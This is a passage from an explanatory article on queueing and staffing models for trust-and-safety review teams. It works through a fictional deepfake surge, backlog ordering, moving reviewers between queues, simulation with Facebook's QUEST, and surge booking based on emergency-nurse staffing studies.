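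When arrivals are steady, a planner can add the time spent on later visits to the average service time. If one deepfake decision in ten leads to a ten-minute appeal, each decision takes an average of four minutes instead of three. The backlog of 40,000 cases then requires nearly 2,700 hours of work. The 1,000 new cases a day take about 67 hours instead of 50, which cuts the spare hours from 50 a day to about 33. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 80 days instead of 40.

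The timing of returns also matters during a surge. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum find that returns need separate treatment when the arrival rate changes noticeably during a customer's stay. A model of an emergency ward on an ordinary day that omits the delay before patients return mostly gets the timing wrong, so shifts start and end too soon. A safety team could make the same mistake by releasing its surge staff when the last new case clears, just before the appeals come in.

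They tested the fluid version on a July 2010 chemical-attack drill in Israel, in which each casualty needed treatment about every 30 minutes. The number of patients in the hospital stayed essentially within the model's 95% confidence band, and leaving out the delay between treatments raised the error by about 45%. The drill was an easy test because it had plenty of doctors, so it could not show how well the model predicts a queue, and because the researchers estimated the average length of stay from the same drill.

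### Reviewers who slow down or hurry

The fluid model also assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed. *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*, by Yom-Tov, Dong and Feldman, reports call-centre data in which service slowed as the queue grew. Hospital researchers have measured similar effects. A variation on the example shows that a slowdown can create two stable states.

Suppose that 350 hours of work arrive each day, ignoring duplicates. Reviewers get through 360 hours of work a day while the backlog is under 1,000 hours, but above that they tire and get through only 324. Each day, 1% of the waiting work also disappears, for instance because users delete their accounts. With the same staff and arrivals, a backlog that starts at 900 hours shrinks to nothing, but one that starts at 1,100 hours grows until it settles at 2,600 hours. At that size, 26 hours of work disappear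 each day, which equals the team's daily shortfall.

In *Service systems with slowdowns*, Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015) analyse a model of this kind, in which servers slow down under load and some customers give up. If speed depends only weakly on load, a change to the usual staffing formula restores normal performance. If it depends strongly, the system switches at random between working well and being overloaded, and they propose admission control to prevent the overload. Because the switching is random, a team could become overloaded after an unlucky week, even without a launch. In their talk on staffing, they say that preventing the problem costs very little.

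Cases can also become harder while they wait. A fraud account that stays open for another week may leave more payments and victims to examine. In *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems*, Selen, Adan and colleagues (2015) model a queue in which anyone who has to wait takes 40% longer to serve. With 15 servers, this slowdown raises the average number of customers present from 10.8 to 34.5, because each delayed customer holds up others, who then take longer themselves.

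This weakens the cμ rule, which ignores the extra work that waiting creates. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, find that the rule can perform very poorly in such systems. The best policy accepts a smaller immediate reduction in harm to keep the queues out of states where they stay long. For example, if old fraud cases take much longer to review than fresh ones, a team may need to review fraud earlier than its cμ score alone would justify.

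Managers may respond to a backlog by asking reviewers to work faster. *When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) shows that this helps only if reviewers finish more cases for good. Suppose a reviewer normally decides 20 deepfake cases an hour and 5% come back for another review, which leaves 19 finished. If the reviewer speeds up to 24 an hour and 25% come back, only 18 are finished. At that speed, the reviewer finishes more cases than before only if fewer than about 21% come back.

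A team that hurries only when it is busy can also get stuck hurrying, because the cases that return keep it busy. In one simulation by Chan and colleagues, the number of customers needing service stayed around 24 for about 220 days, then rose to around 40, although the average arrival rate never changed.

### What to do with an old backlog

The order in which reviewers work through an old backlog affects both the harm and the turnaround figures. Suppose deepfake cases return to 1,000 a day, with no duplicates or slowdown, and reviewers keep spending 100 hours a day on them. Over the 50 days from the launch until the queue is empty, 100,000 cases arrive, and they wait ten days on average, whatever order reviewers take them in.

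Reviewing the oldest cases first spreads the delay evenly, and no case waits more than 20 days. But the turnaround figure lags behind the delay that new cases face. On day 10, reviewers are deciding cases less than a week old, while a case that arrives that day will wait 20 days. The figure peaks on day 30, long after the surge has ended.

If reviewers review the newest cases first, they decide 60,000 cases almost at once, and the other 40,000 wait 25 days on average. The median turnaround is close to zero, but some victims from the first day wait 50 days. Reports based only on decided cases would look excellent throughout the surge because they omit the cases still waiting.

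For these deepfakes, reviewing the newest cases first still prevents far more harm. At an expiry rate of 0.2 per hour, a deepfake that has waited a day has less than a 1% chance of still doing harm. Reviewing 60,000 fresh cases prevents about 1.5 million units of harm. Reviewing the oldest first prevents less than 2% of that, because almost every case expires before its turn. Oldest-first suits fraud if the harm per hour rises with age, because the oldest cases then do the most damage.

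A separate clearing team is a compromise. The US tax agency used special teams on its paper backlog. But if the fictional company assigns all 50 spare hours to old cases, the remaining reviewers have 310 hours for 310 hours of new work. They run at 100% utilisation, and a second backlog forms. Assigning 25 hours keeps their utilisation at about 93% but doubles the clearing time to 80 days. The company can avoid some of this delay by letting the clearing team help whenever new cases pile up. Having two queues also lets the company make turnaround look shorter, by publishing only the figure for new cases or by restarting the clock when a case moves between queues.

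Software can decide old cases in bulk. If it settles 80% of the 40,000, reviewers are left with 8,000, or eight days of work at 50 spare hours a day. If 5% of the software's decisions are wrong, it makes 1,600 mistakes. Even if every mistake led to a ten-minute appeal, the appeals would take about 270 hours, compared with the 1,600 hours the software saved. But a victim whose deepfake the software wrongly left up may not know they can appeal. When victims do come back, their cases are usually recorded as new, so the figures leave out their first wait.

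Closing cases unreviewed removes the backlog immediately. If the company calculates turnaround only from reviewed cases, the figure leaves out the longest waits. Before closing the cases, the company could review 400 at random, which takes 20 hours and estimates the share of violations to within about five percentage points. A sample that small would probably miss a handful of very serious cases among the 40,000, so the company should search for those separately and keep any case that it may have to report by law. Closing a case also doesn't help the person who reported it, who may report it again. A team should therefore track turnaround, the age of its oldest open case, counted from the first report, and the number of cases it closes without a human decision.

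## What theory says about moving reviewers between queues

In the calculations so far, any reviewer can work in any harm area at full speed. In practice, reviewers who change area have to learn or refresh a policy, get access to different tools and adjust to different material, then repeat some of this when they return. These *switching costs* affect whether a move is worth making and how long it has to last.

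### How long a move must last

Suppose a fraud reviewer at the fictional company goes to help with deepfakes. They spend four hours training on arrival and four hours catching up on return, and in between they work at 70% of the speed of a practised deepfake reviewer. The cμ rule scores work by the hourly harm that one hour of review ends. Fraud scores 36 and deepfakes score 100, so this reviewer scores 70 on deepfakes. If they are away for T working hours, they end 70(T − 4) units of hourly harm. Had they stayed, they would have ended 36(T + 4), since they would not have needed the four hours to catch up. The move therefore ends more harm only if it lasts longer than about 12.5 hours, which is just over two shifts at six productive hours a day.

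More generally, if the visiting reviewer works at a fraction s of full speed and loses L hours after each move, the break-even absence is L(100s + 36)/(100s − 36). The table gives this absence in working hours.

| Speed in the new area | 1 hour lost at each end | 4 hours lost at each end | 12 hours lost at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 12.5 | 37.4 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 24.6 | 73.7 |
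| 40% | 19 | 76 | 228 |

Break-even time rises in proportion to training time, but much faster as a visiting reviewer's speed falls. At 36% of full speed, a visitor stops no more harm than they would at home, so no stay is long enough to break even. Just above that level, a small error in estimating speed greatly changes the break-even time. With four hours lost at each end of the stay, a visitor at 50% speed breaks even after about four shifts, while one at 40% needs nearly thirteen, which is longer than the ten-day launch.

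Even when a move is worthwhile, its benefit is much smaller than the index suggests. If switching caused no losses, moving one fraud reviewer for all 60 working hours of the launch would end an extra 3,840 units of hourly harm. With the losses in the example, the move would end an extra 1,616.

Training before the launch helps because reviewers then avoid the arrival loss during the surge. If the fraud reviewer already knows the deepfake policy and loses only the four hours on return, the move breaks even after 4.2 hours, less than one shift. Training 19 fraud reviewers for four hours each would take 76 hours, or about a day and a half of the team's spare time in a normal week.

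These break-even times hold only under the cμ rule. Under the cμ/θ rule, which suits cases that expire before anyone reads them, an hour on fraud scores 1,800 and a visiting reviewer's hour on deepfakes scores 350. Moving a reviewer from fraud to deepfakes is therefore not worthwhile for any length of stay.

### Why reviewers should stay where they are

Queueing theorists call the time lost on a move a *set-up time*, a term from factories, where workers reset a machine between products. Duenyas and Van Oyen's *Heuristic Scheduling of Parallel Heterogeneous Queues with Set-Ups* (1996) studies one server and several queues, each with its own delay cost, service times and set-up time. A companion paper, *Stochastic scheduling of parallel queues with set-up costs* (1995), gives each switch a cost instead of a set-up time. In both, the researchers could describe only part of the best policy, so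 they proposed simple rules of thumb and tested them numerically. The problem is hard because the best choice now depends on where the server already is and how much work is waiting in the other queues, as well as on the scores.

Frequent switching leaves a busy reviewer too little time for the cases. Suppose one reviewer alternates between two queues and loses four hours at each switch, or eight hours in a full round. If the cases from both queues fill a share ρ of the reviewer's time, a round of C hours must contain ρC hours of review plus the eight lost hours, so C must be at least 8/(1 − ρ). At 80% utilisation a round takes at least 40 working hours, or nearly seven shifts, and at 90% it takes at least 80. The busier the reviewer, the longer they should stay on each queue, although a manager with two growing queues will be tempted to switch them more often.

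A reviewer already working on the queue with the highest score should stay until it is empty, because switching to any other queue would require a set-up and prevent less harm per hour. A reviewer on a lower-scoring queue should leave it only when enough work has piled up elsewhere to justify the move. In the break-even example, the reassigned fraud reviewer spends 8.5 hours actually reviewing deepfakes, at 14 cases an hour. The company should therefore move a fraud reviewer only if there are about 120 deepfakes that its regular deepfake reviewers would not get to, and another 120 for each additional reviewer it moves.

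A team that constantly re-ranks its queues will ignore that threshold. When harm rises with a case's age, the generalised cμ rule keeps the queues' scores close together, so a handful of new cases can reverse the order. A reviewer who switched queues every morning to follow the new ranking would spend four of their six productive hours settling in.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold to start an action and a different one to stop it. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The company might send reviewers to deepfakes when that queue passes 3,000 cases and return them to their usual queues when it falls below 500. Between those levels, nobody moves. *Maximum weight matching with hysteresis in overloaded queues with setups* (Armony, Chan and Bambos, 2016) covers rules of this type for systems that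 are overloaded, as the fictional company is.

### A control that starts and stops by itself

Perry and Whitt's *Responding to Unexpected Overloads in Large-Scale Service Systems* (2009) presents a complete procedure that uses thresholds. The procedure is for two large call centres that normally work separately. Agents at each centre can take the other's calls, though perhaps more slowly, and the managers don't know when an overload will come or how large it will be.

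In the example, the procedure has fraud reviewers start helping with deepfakes when Q<sub>d</sub> − rQ<sub>f</sub> is more than k. Q<sub>d</sub> and Q<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of cases waiting in the deepfake and fraud queues, r is the ratio at which the company wants to hold the two queues, and k is a margin that prevents false alarms. If r is 2, k is 500, and 600 fraud cases are waiting, help starts when the deepfake queue passes 1,700. If the company normally has ten reviewers on deepfakes, they clear 1,200 of the 6,000 cases that arrive each day of the launch, so the queue grows by 200 an hour. Starting from 200 cases, it reaches the threshold in seven and a half hours.

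Once help has started, each fraud reviewer who finishes a case applies the same formula, taking a deepfake if the deepfake queue is still above the line and a fraud case otherwise. The line rises as the fraud queue grows. With 1,500 fraud cases waiting, help continues only while there are more than 3,500 deepfakes. The two queues therefore settle near the chosen ratio without anyone calculating how many people to move. In simulations, this rule did better than the best fixed division of staff, even though the fixed division was based on known arrival rates and the rule did not use them.

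The margin has to be larger than a queue's normal fluctuations, which grow roughly with the square root of the team's size. *Diffusion Approximation for an Overloaded X Model Via a Stochastic Averaging Principle* (2010) gives the mathematical condition. In the *Electronic Companion* to the original paper, Perry and Whitt (2009) used margins of 10 calls with 100 agents per centre and 20 calls with 400.

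The companion also contains a simulation without a margin. Two centres had 100 agents each and ran at 99% utilisation, with agents working at 80% speed on the other centre's calls. Neither centre was overloaded, and without rebalancing each had an average of ten callers waiting. When agents kept rebalancing the queues, about 39% of them ended up on the other centre's calls. Each centre's capacity fell from 100 to 92.2, the average queue rose to 34, and the share of callers who hung up rose from 2% to 7%. Adding a margin of ten calls prevented most of these losses.

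Help is also allowed in only one direction at a time. When reviewers work more slowly outside their own area, two-way help is wasteful, because a fraud reviewer on deepfakes and a deepfake reviewer on fraud would both get through more cases if they swapped places. The original control applied this rule strictly, so fraud reviewers could not start on deepfakes until deepfake reviewers had finished every fraud case they had borrowed.

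That strictness slowed the response when an overload changed direction. Perry and Whitt (2013), in *Achieving Rapid Recovery in an Overload Control for Large-Scale Service Systems*, simulated two centres with 1,000 agents each, where the overload switched sides while every agent at one centre was handling calls borrowed from the other. Waiting for all the borrowed calls to clear before help could reverse took about 21 average call lengths. Allowing the reversal once only ten remained cut the wait to about nine, so the last 1% of the calls had accounted for more than half the delay.

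A safety team can't copy the control exactly, because the model allows for slower work by people helping in another queue but not for the time they need to settle in. A reviewer who loses four hours at each change can't alternate between queues all day as a call-centre agent can, so the company would have to use the threshold to trigger a move of several days instead of deciding again at every case. The call-centre tests also covered much shorter periods. In one, calls averaged five minutes and the overload lasted five hours.

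### When helping makes the queues longer

Sending agents to help with another queue can keep a system overloaded after the original overload has ended. In their 2013 simulations, Perry and Whitt set up two centres of 100 agents, each receiving calls at 98% of its capacity, and made agents ten times slower on the other centre's calls. At that speed, moving three agents to the other centre's calls is enough to push a centre's capacity below its arrival rate. The simulation started with no queues and every agent on their own centre's calls, but with thresholds that were too low, the share of agents helping the other centre swung between none and all, and the queues kept growing.

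The swings come from delay. Suppose the agents at centre B start helping centre A. They work slowly, so B's own queue grows until it is longer than A's. But A's agents cannot help B until nearly all of B's agents have finished their borrowed calls, so B's queue keeps growing. By then the gap is so large that all of A's agents switch to helping B, and A's queue grows in the same way.

In *Chattering and Congestion Collapse in an Overload Switching Control*, Perry and Whitt (2016) used a fluid model to analyse switching staff between queues during an overload. They use *chattering* to mean repeatedly overshooting the line the system should follow, and *congestion collapse* to mean an overload that the control itself causes. They proved that the swings can continue forever in the fluid model even when arrivals are below capacity. Their numerical results suggest that the same staff, arrivals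 and thresholds can produce either a calm state or a permanent cycle, depending on where the system starts. Real systems also vary randomly, so an unlucky run of arrivals could push a calm team into the cycle.

The extreme numbers were chosen to make the mathematics tractable, and a tenfold slowdown is unlikely for trained reviewers. A 2013 simulation with milder numbers is more relevant. Agents worked at half speed on the other centre's calls, some callers hung up, and the centres were recovering from an overload. Agents still switched back and forth between the two centres' calls throughout. Raising the activation threshold from 10 calls to 35 nearly ended the switching. Queue lengths had shown little sign of the problem, so a safety team should count the reviewers working outside their own area as well as the cases waiting.

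The fictional company can fail to clear its backlog even without any swings. If 30 reviewers are still working outside their own areas at 70% speed after the surge, each loses 1.8 hours a day, for a total of 54. The team has only 50 spare hours a day, so the 2,000-hour backlog grows by four hours a day. With 20 reviewers outside their areas, the team has 14 spare hours a day and needs 143 days to clear the backlog. With ten, it needs about 63 days, compared with 40 if everyone worked at full speed.

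A manager who sees long queues in every area will be reluctant to send helpers back to their own areas, even though the helpers are part of the reason the queues are long. The company can't send them all back, because the backlog consists of deepfakes, and ten deepfake reviewers with only ten spare hours a day between them would need 200 days to clear it alone. It should start with people who are filling in for each other. If a fraud reviewer on deepfakes trades places with a deepfake reviewer on fraud, the team gains 3.6 hours a day and both queues keep the same number of reviewers.

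The trap also depends on visitors staying slow, as they do in the models. If the 30 visitors reached 90% speed after a few weeks, they would lose only 18 hours a day and the backlog would shrink. Sending them back to their own queues then would waste the practice they had gained.

### Teaching each reviewer a second area

Every move so far requires *cross-trained reviewers*, who are qualified to decide cases in more than one harm area. Training all 60 reviewers in all four areas would take 180 extra qualifications. In a *chain*, each team learns one extra area, which takes only 60 extra qualifications and links all four areas in a loop. In the example, the child sexual exploitation team could learn violence, the violence team fraud, the fraud team deepfakes, and the deepfake team child sexual exploitation.

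Suppose these teams have 12, 19, 19 and 10 reviewers respectively. On a normal day the first three have 12, 14 and 14 spare hours. When deepfakes surge, only the fraud team can help directly, but violence reviewers can cover for fraud reviewers, and child sexual exploitation reviewers can cover for violence reviewers. If everyone worked at full speed, all 40 spare hours would reach the deepfake queue, just as they would if every reviewer could work in every harm area.

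This result weakens when reviewers are slower outside their own area, because time is lost at every link in the chain. At 70% speed, an hour from the child sexual exploitation team provides 0.7 hours of violence review, which frees 0.49 hours for fraud and then 0.34 hours for deepfakes. In total, the 40 spare hours yield about 21 hours of deepfake review, compared with 28 if every spare reviewer could go straight to deepfakes at the same 70% speed. Delivering those 21 hours also takes the equivalent of nearly eleven reviewers working outside their own area, which brings the company closer to the trap described above. A chain works best when it has few links and reviewers practise their second area regularly enough to be quick at it.

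A chain also provides less help when one link is missing. If the violence team's fraud training has lapsed, only the fraud team's own 14 spare hours can move, and deepfakes gain about ten hours a day instead of 21. A surge in a neighbouring area has a similar effect. A video generator could easily increase impersonation scams along with deepfakes, and an extra 30 hours of fraud work a day would use up all the help before any reached the deepfake queue. No chain can make up a shortfall of 200 hours when the other teams have only 40 to spare. A chain also limits which queues the company can choose to neglect. At most 19 fraud reviewers can move to deepfakes, where they would provide 80 hours a day.

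Closing the loop also creates a risk of collapse from constant rebalancing, which Perry and Whitt point out cannot happen if the map of who may handle what contains no loop. In a closed chain, every reviewer can end up working one queue away from their own. At 70% speed, the company would lose 108 hours a day, leaving 252 hours of capacity for 310 hours of normal work. Leaving out the link from deepfakes to child sexual exploitation would prevent this and spare the deepfake team some of the most distressing and restricted material, but nobody could then help if child sexual exploitation cases surged. Thresholds would still be needed, because the researchers expect delayed switching to cause trouble in systems without loops too.

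### Moving people only at the start of a shift

Managers often can't move staff whenever a queue changes. In many emergency departments, for instance, nurses can work in different areas but change area only at the start of an 8- to 12-hour shift. Talpur and Sarhangian (2026), in *Review-Period Sensitivity in Multiclass Queue Scheduling*, explain why the cμ rule is no longer the best policy under this restriction. The rule assigns everyone to the most urgent queue, which may be empty by the middle of the shift, leaving the staff there with nothing to do while patients wait elsewhere.

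Moving reviewers at the start of a shift is still valuable. In simulations of emergency departments, moving nurses this way reduced the expected cost of waiting by 10% to 50% in some conditions, compared with keeping every nurse in one area.

Talpur and Sarhangian use a fluid model to find the best policy for any number of queues. At the start of each shift, the manager gives the queue with the highest cμ at least enough staff to empty it by the end of the shift, or everyone if there are too few staff to do that. The next queue gets staff only after that. To find the minimum for a queue, the manager adds the cases waiting to those expected during the shift, then divides the total by the number one person can finish in a shift.

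For the fictional company, violence comes first. If 120 cases are waiting in the morning, 400 more will arrive during the day, and each reviewer decides 24 a day, violence needs 22 reviewers. Child sexual exploitation comes next and needs 12, with 60 cases waiting, 300 arriving and 30 decided per reviewer. The other 26 reviewers go to deepfakes, which has enough cases to occupy far more, and fraud gets none. A manager might send extra reviewers to violence so that its queue empties earlier in the day, but must weigh the harm this prevents against the time those reviewers would later spend idle. Because arrivals vary at random, emptying the violence queue on most evenings would take a few more people than the formula gives.

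Moving reviewers infrequently does the most harm when the top queue is much more urgent than the rest. The manager then has good reason to staff it heavily and empty it early, while the other queues grow until the next chance to move people. If the queues are similarly urgent, the manager can spread staff more evenly, and the time between moves matters less.

The timing of the moves matters as well as their frequency. In one of Talpur and Sarhangian's examples, the urgent queue empties after 16 units of time. A manager who can move staff every 8 units does as well as one who can move them at any moment, because one of the opportunities falls exactly when the queue empties. A manager who can move them every 6 units does worse, despite having more opportunities. In simulations of a small system with random arrivals, this effect disappeared and longer intervals gave worse results. A team of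 60 would therefore gain little from fine-tuning the interval, but it should still schedule a decision for about the time it expects an urgent queue to clear.

During a long overload, slightly shortening the interval between decisions about moving reviewers may help very little. When the lower-priority queue never clears and the urgent one empties before the first chance to move people, each hour cut from the interval helps more than the previous hour cut. Going from weekly to twice-weekly decisions could then help less per day cut than going from twice-weekly to daily.

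Like the call-centre control, this model leaves out the time people lose when they switch areas. A fraud reviewer with a break-even time of 12.5 hours would not make up the lost time in a move that lasted one six-hour shift. The company could still check its queues every morning, as long as every reviewer it moved stayed in the new area for at least three shifts.

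## Simulations of reviewer assignment and surge staffing

Each formula so far handles only one or two complications, but a launch brings them all at once. *Discrete-event simulation* can handle them together. The software keeps a clock and a list of coming events, such as a case arriving, a reviewer finishing or a shift ending. It jumps to the next event, updates the queues, gives any free reviewer a case and works out when that reviewer will finish. It also records how long each simulated case waited, so nobody has to solve an equation for the average wait.

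The drawback of a simulation is that its results cover only the cases the team ran. A team can see from the cμ rule why one queue should come first and how a change in a delay cost would affect that order, but it has to rerun a simulation to find the effect.

### Facebook's queue simulator

Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the simulator that Facebook, now Meta, built for its own review queues. They explain why they did not rely on the version of the cμ rule that Mandelbaum and Stolyar extended to reviewers with different skills. The theory assumes steady arrivals and enough staff to keep up, and Facebook had neither. It also assumes that the team knows, when a case arrives, how its harm will grow over time, and that this growth speeds up. On Facebook, harm depends on views, which may level off, and on severity, which nobody knows until someone reviews the post.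 The rule also requires the rate at which harm is growing at a given moment. Views arrive one at a time, so a team has to count them over some period to estimate that rate, and the theory doesn't specify how long the period should be.

Facebook still scores cases in a similar way. Its *review value* is the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort of reviewing. A simple version uses predicted views, severity and review time, so it is closely related to the cμ rule. Makhijani and colleagues do, however, distrust using formulas to predict how long cases will wait.

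QUEST starts from records of past cases, which give each case's arrival time, flag source, classifier score, final decision, review length and growth in views. It also replays each case's route, since reviewers skip cases, transfer them to other queues, or pause a video and return to it later. For staffing, it uses reviewers' login and logout times and a list of each reviewer's skills, which determine the queues they may work on. A simulated reviewer takes the highest-priority case from those queues. Reviewer hours were hard to count because a working day includes idle periods, which Facebook estimated from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity.

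In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. A manager proposes giving queue B to Texas. The work rises from 1,601 hours to 1,653 and the reviewer hours stay at 1,660, so utilisation goes from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

The simplest queueing formula would have shown a similar problem. With one reviewer, turnaround is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. Spare time falls from 59 hours to 7 under the plan, which implies that turnaround rises about eightfold. A manager could have rejected the plan from the two utilisation figures alone, without a simulator. The simulator is more useful for working out things the formula doesn't cover, such as which hours of the day are worst or what happens if half of queue B moves.

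These numbers illustrate the method and are not a record of what happened at Facebook. Makhijani and colleagues based the hours on historical data but simulated the turnaround times. They also used simulated data for the paper's plots and disguised the numbers on the vertical axes to protect company information. They don't report how closely QUEST's turnaround times matched real ones.

They also tested two ways of dividing reviewers among 51 queues, grouped into segments A, B and C. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C. One method ranked the segments A, B, C and always sent reviewers to the highest-ranked segment with cases waiting. The other used fixed shares, drawing each reviewer's next case from B with 40% probability and from A or C with 60%. Strict ranking achieved more review value when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all of them worked on A. Fixed shares did better when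 there were more reviewers. This is weaker support for fixed shares than it seems, because the ranking put B ahead of the more valuable C, and a ranking of A, C, B might have beaten both methods.

Makhijani and colleagues also warn that a ranking can starve a queue if everyone qualified to work on it is also qualified for a higher-ranked one. Cross-training can therefore hurt the lowest queue unless a few reviewers stay reserved for it.

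For urgent reports, QUEST tested a score that needs no view count, so it would suit private conversations. The score is the predicted probability that a case will need escalation, plus α times a term that grows as the case waits. A low α puts likely emergencies first. Raising it means fewer routine cases miss their deadlines, but emergencies wait longer. A team can try different values on last month's cases before choosing one.

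### Rehearsing a launch

To simulate a launch, a team adds artificial cases to the replay. Makhijani and colleagues, for example, describe adding 200 hours of work to a queue. The fictional company would add 250 hours of deepfake cases a day for ten days, on top of the usual 50. It could copy past deepfake cases at random until it had 6,000 a day, which preserves the mix of quick and slow reviews.

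Cases from a new video generator may not resemble past ones. If each took four minutes to review instead of three, 6,000 cases a day would need 400 hours of review instead of 300, and the daily shortfall would grow from 200 hours to 300. The team should run the simulation with longer reviews as well as with more cases.

QUEST takes a case's review time from the historical record, so in the simulation a fraud reviewer who moved to deepfakes would work as fast as the specialist who handled the original case. The fictional company would also need to program in the 70% speed of moved reviewers and the four hours lost at each end of a move. Otherwise the simulation would recommend too many moves.

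The company can then compare plans, such as keeping everyone in place, moving ten fraud reviewers for the whole launch, or booking surge staff. It should test every plan on the same random cases, because otherwise one plan may look better only because its runs drew fewer cases. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) uses this technique to compare staffing levels. As with a real backlog, the company should record turnaround, the age of the oldest case, and the number of cases that expire unreviewed. Replaying an earlier surge and comparing the result with what happened would show whether the simulator is reliable.

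A simulation can show that a plan works at 6,000 cases a day and fails at 9,000, but it can't predict which volume the launch will bring. The number of surge staff needed depends mostly on that volume.

### How many surge reviewers to book

To handle ordinary random variation in workload, planners use *square-root staffing*, which goes back to the telephone engineer A. K. Erlang in 1917. They calculate R, the number of reviewers needed if everyone were always busy, then add a margin proportional to √R, because random fluctuations grow with the square root of the workload.

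On a normal day, the fictional company's 310 hours of work need 51.7 reviewers at six hours each. The square root of 51.7 is 7.2, so a staff of 60 leaves a margin of about 1.16 times that square root. A company with twice as much work would need about 115 reviewers to keep the same multiple, instead of 120. During the launch, 560 hours of work need 93.3 reviewers, and a margin of the same multiple brings the total to 105. The company would need 45 extra reviewers. Adding only 34 would barely cover the work and leave utilisation at 99%.

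This calculation assumes that the company knows how many cases to expect on average. If its forecast of total work is wrong by 20%, the error on a normal day is more than ten reviewers, which is larger than the whole margin. Being larger doesn't help much, because the same percentage error at a company ten times as large amounts to ten times as many reviewers. Before a launch, a forecast could easily be wrong by half.

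A team can instead treat the number of reviewers it will need as uncertain and compare the price of booking early with the price of booking late. Suppose a shift booked ahead costs 1 and an emergency shift costs *e*. Booking one more reviewer ahead always costs 1, and it saves *e* if the team needs that reviewer. If P is the chance of needing more reviewers than the team has already booked, the extra booking is worthwhile when *e*P is greater than 1. The team should therefore keep booking until P falls to 1/*e*.

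If an emergency shift costs five times as much as one booked in advance, the company should book enough shifts that the chance of needing more is one in five, which means covering demand up to its 80th percentile. If it costs 1.8 times as much, the company should book only to about the 44th percentile and expect to call people in at short notice on about 56% of days.

Suppose the company thinks the launch could require anywhere from 0 to 60 extra reviewers, with each number equally likely. The 44th percentile is 27 reviewers and the 80th is 48. The table gives the expected cost per day, in multiples of the cost of one shift booked ahead.

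| Reviewers booked ahead | Cost if an emergency shift costs 1.8 | Cost if an emergency shift costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 150 |
| 27 | 43 | 72 |
| 48 | 50 | 54 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

If emergency shifts are expensive, booking too few people costs much more than booking too many. Booking all 60 costs only 11% more than the best choice, while booking 27 costs a third more. A planner who is unsure of *e* should therefore lean toward booking more people.

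### Emergency nurses as a test

In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong (2025) combine the booking rule with square-root staffing. Weeks ahead, a hospital books a base level of nurses from a rough forecast. Just before the shift, a better forecast gives the likely arrival rate, and the hospital calls in enough surge nurses to reach the square-root level for that rate. They assume base pay of $45 an hour and surge pay of $67.50, so *e* is 1.5. Before any allowance for ordinary variation, a hospital following the rule books to the 33rd percentile and calls in surge nurses for two shifts out of three.

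They prove that surge staff save the most when uncertainty about the arrival rate is larger than ordinary random variation. An exponent, α, describes how this uncertainty grows with volume. It is 0.5 if uncertainty grows like ordinary variation and 1 if it grows in proportion to volume. They estimate α at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.99), using records from a New York emergency department from February 2018 to January 2019. At 0.77, quadrupling the number of patients multiplies the uncertainty by 2.9, compared with 2 under ordinary variation.

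The second forecast used data including recent arrivals, the weather and Google searches for flu, but it reduced the typical error only from 15.9 patients per shift to 14.0. In a simulation of the department, the two-stage plan met the same targets for waiting as a formula that schedules all staff in advance, and its staffing costs were still 9.8% to 16.5% lower, a saving of $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year.

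That saving is probably too optimistic. Hu and colleagues fitted their forecasts to the same year that the simulation replayed. The two-stage plan could also respond to the number of patients present at the start of each shift, which a plan fixed weeks earlier can't do. The formula they compared it with may also be a weak baseline. Yang and Shen simulated a model of the same hospital and searched for the best roster without surge staff. Its combined cost of staff and waiting was 7% lower than that of the two-stage formula. Adding surge staff to their method saved only another 0.6%, and at most 1.7% when they tripled the variance of the arrival rate.

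Both formulas assume the queue has reached its long-run average in each shift, but a 12-hour shift can end before that happens. Yang and Shen avoid this assumption by simulating whole weeks. They produce a table in advance that shows how many surge staff to call in for each range of the forecast. In the hospital model, their method cost about 8% to 13% less than the formula by Hu and colleagues. Patients waited about 4 minutes on average under the formula, compared with 15 under the table, because the formula called in more than six times as many surge nurses. The cost comparison therefore depends on the price that both teams put on waiting.

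Yang and Shen's test of a single shift, with more uncertain arrivals and a high cost of waiting, is more relevant to a launch. In that test, surge staff cut costs by 18.6% compared with the best fixed roster. A hospital that can predict Monday's demand from past Mondays can do nearly as well with the right fixed roster, but a company with a new product has no past demand to plan from.

The second forecast has to be accurate enough to act on, and during a launch, one morning's arrivals are a poor basis for calling in forty people. When Hu and colleagues simulated large errors in this forecast, a plan that treated it as exact cost more than having no surge staff, while a plan that allowed for the errors still saved money.

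### When the extra staff don't come

A hospital tried the two-stage plan in the summer of 2022. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared 69 days under the plan with the 57 days before it. Adjusted for patient numbers and waits, staffing cost $162 less per hour under the plan. Average waits rose from about 29 minutes to 33. But managers reported that they couldn't find enough nurses on 40.6% of day shifts, and the department was short of the recommended level by 3.5 nurses on average. Part of the saving may therefore come from unfilled shifts, and a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't separate that from the effect of better planning.

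The booking rule assumes that an emergency shift is always available at a price. *Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) simulated what happens when it isn't, using data from 81 wards in three English hospitals. The study compared three rosters, set to cover 80% of average demand, average demand, or the 90th percentile of demand. In each simulated shift, some staff call in sick. If a ward is then at least 15% short of what its patients need, the hospital first tries to move spare staff from other wards, then to hire from its own pool of temporary staff, and finally to hire from an agency. In the main scenario, fewer than half the requests for temporary staff succeed, as happened at one of the real hospitals.

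| Roster | Staff cost per patient per day, limited temporary staff | Deaths compared with average roster | Staff cost per patient per day, unlimited temporary staff | Deaths compared with average roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of average demand | £118 | +8.3% | £138 | +1.9% |
| Average demand | £133 | | £144 | |
| 90th percentile | £140 | −4.5% | £149 | −3.0% |

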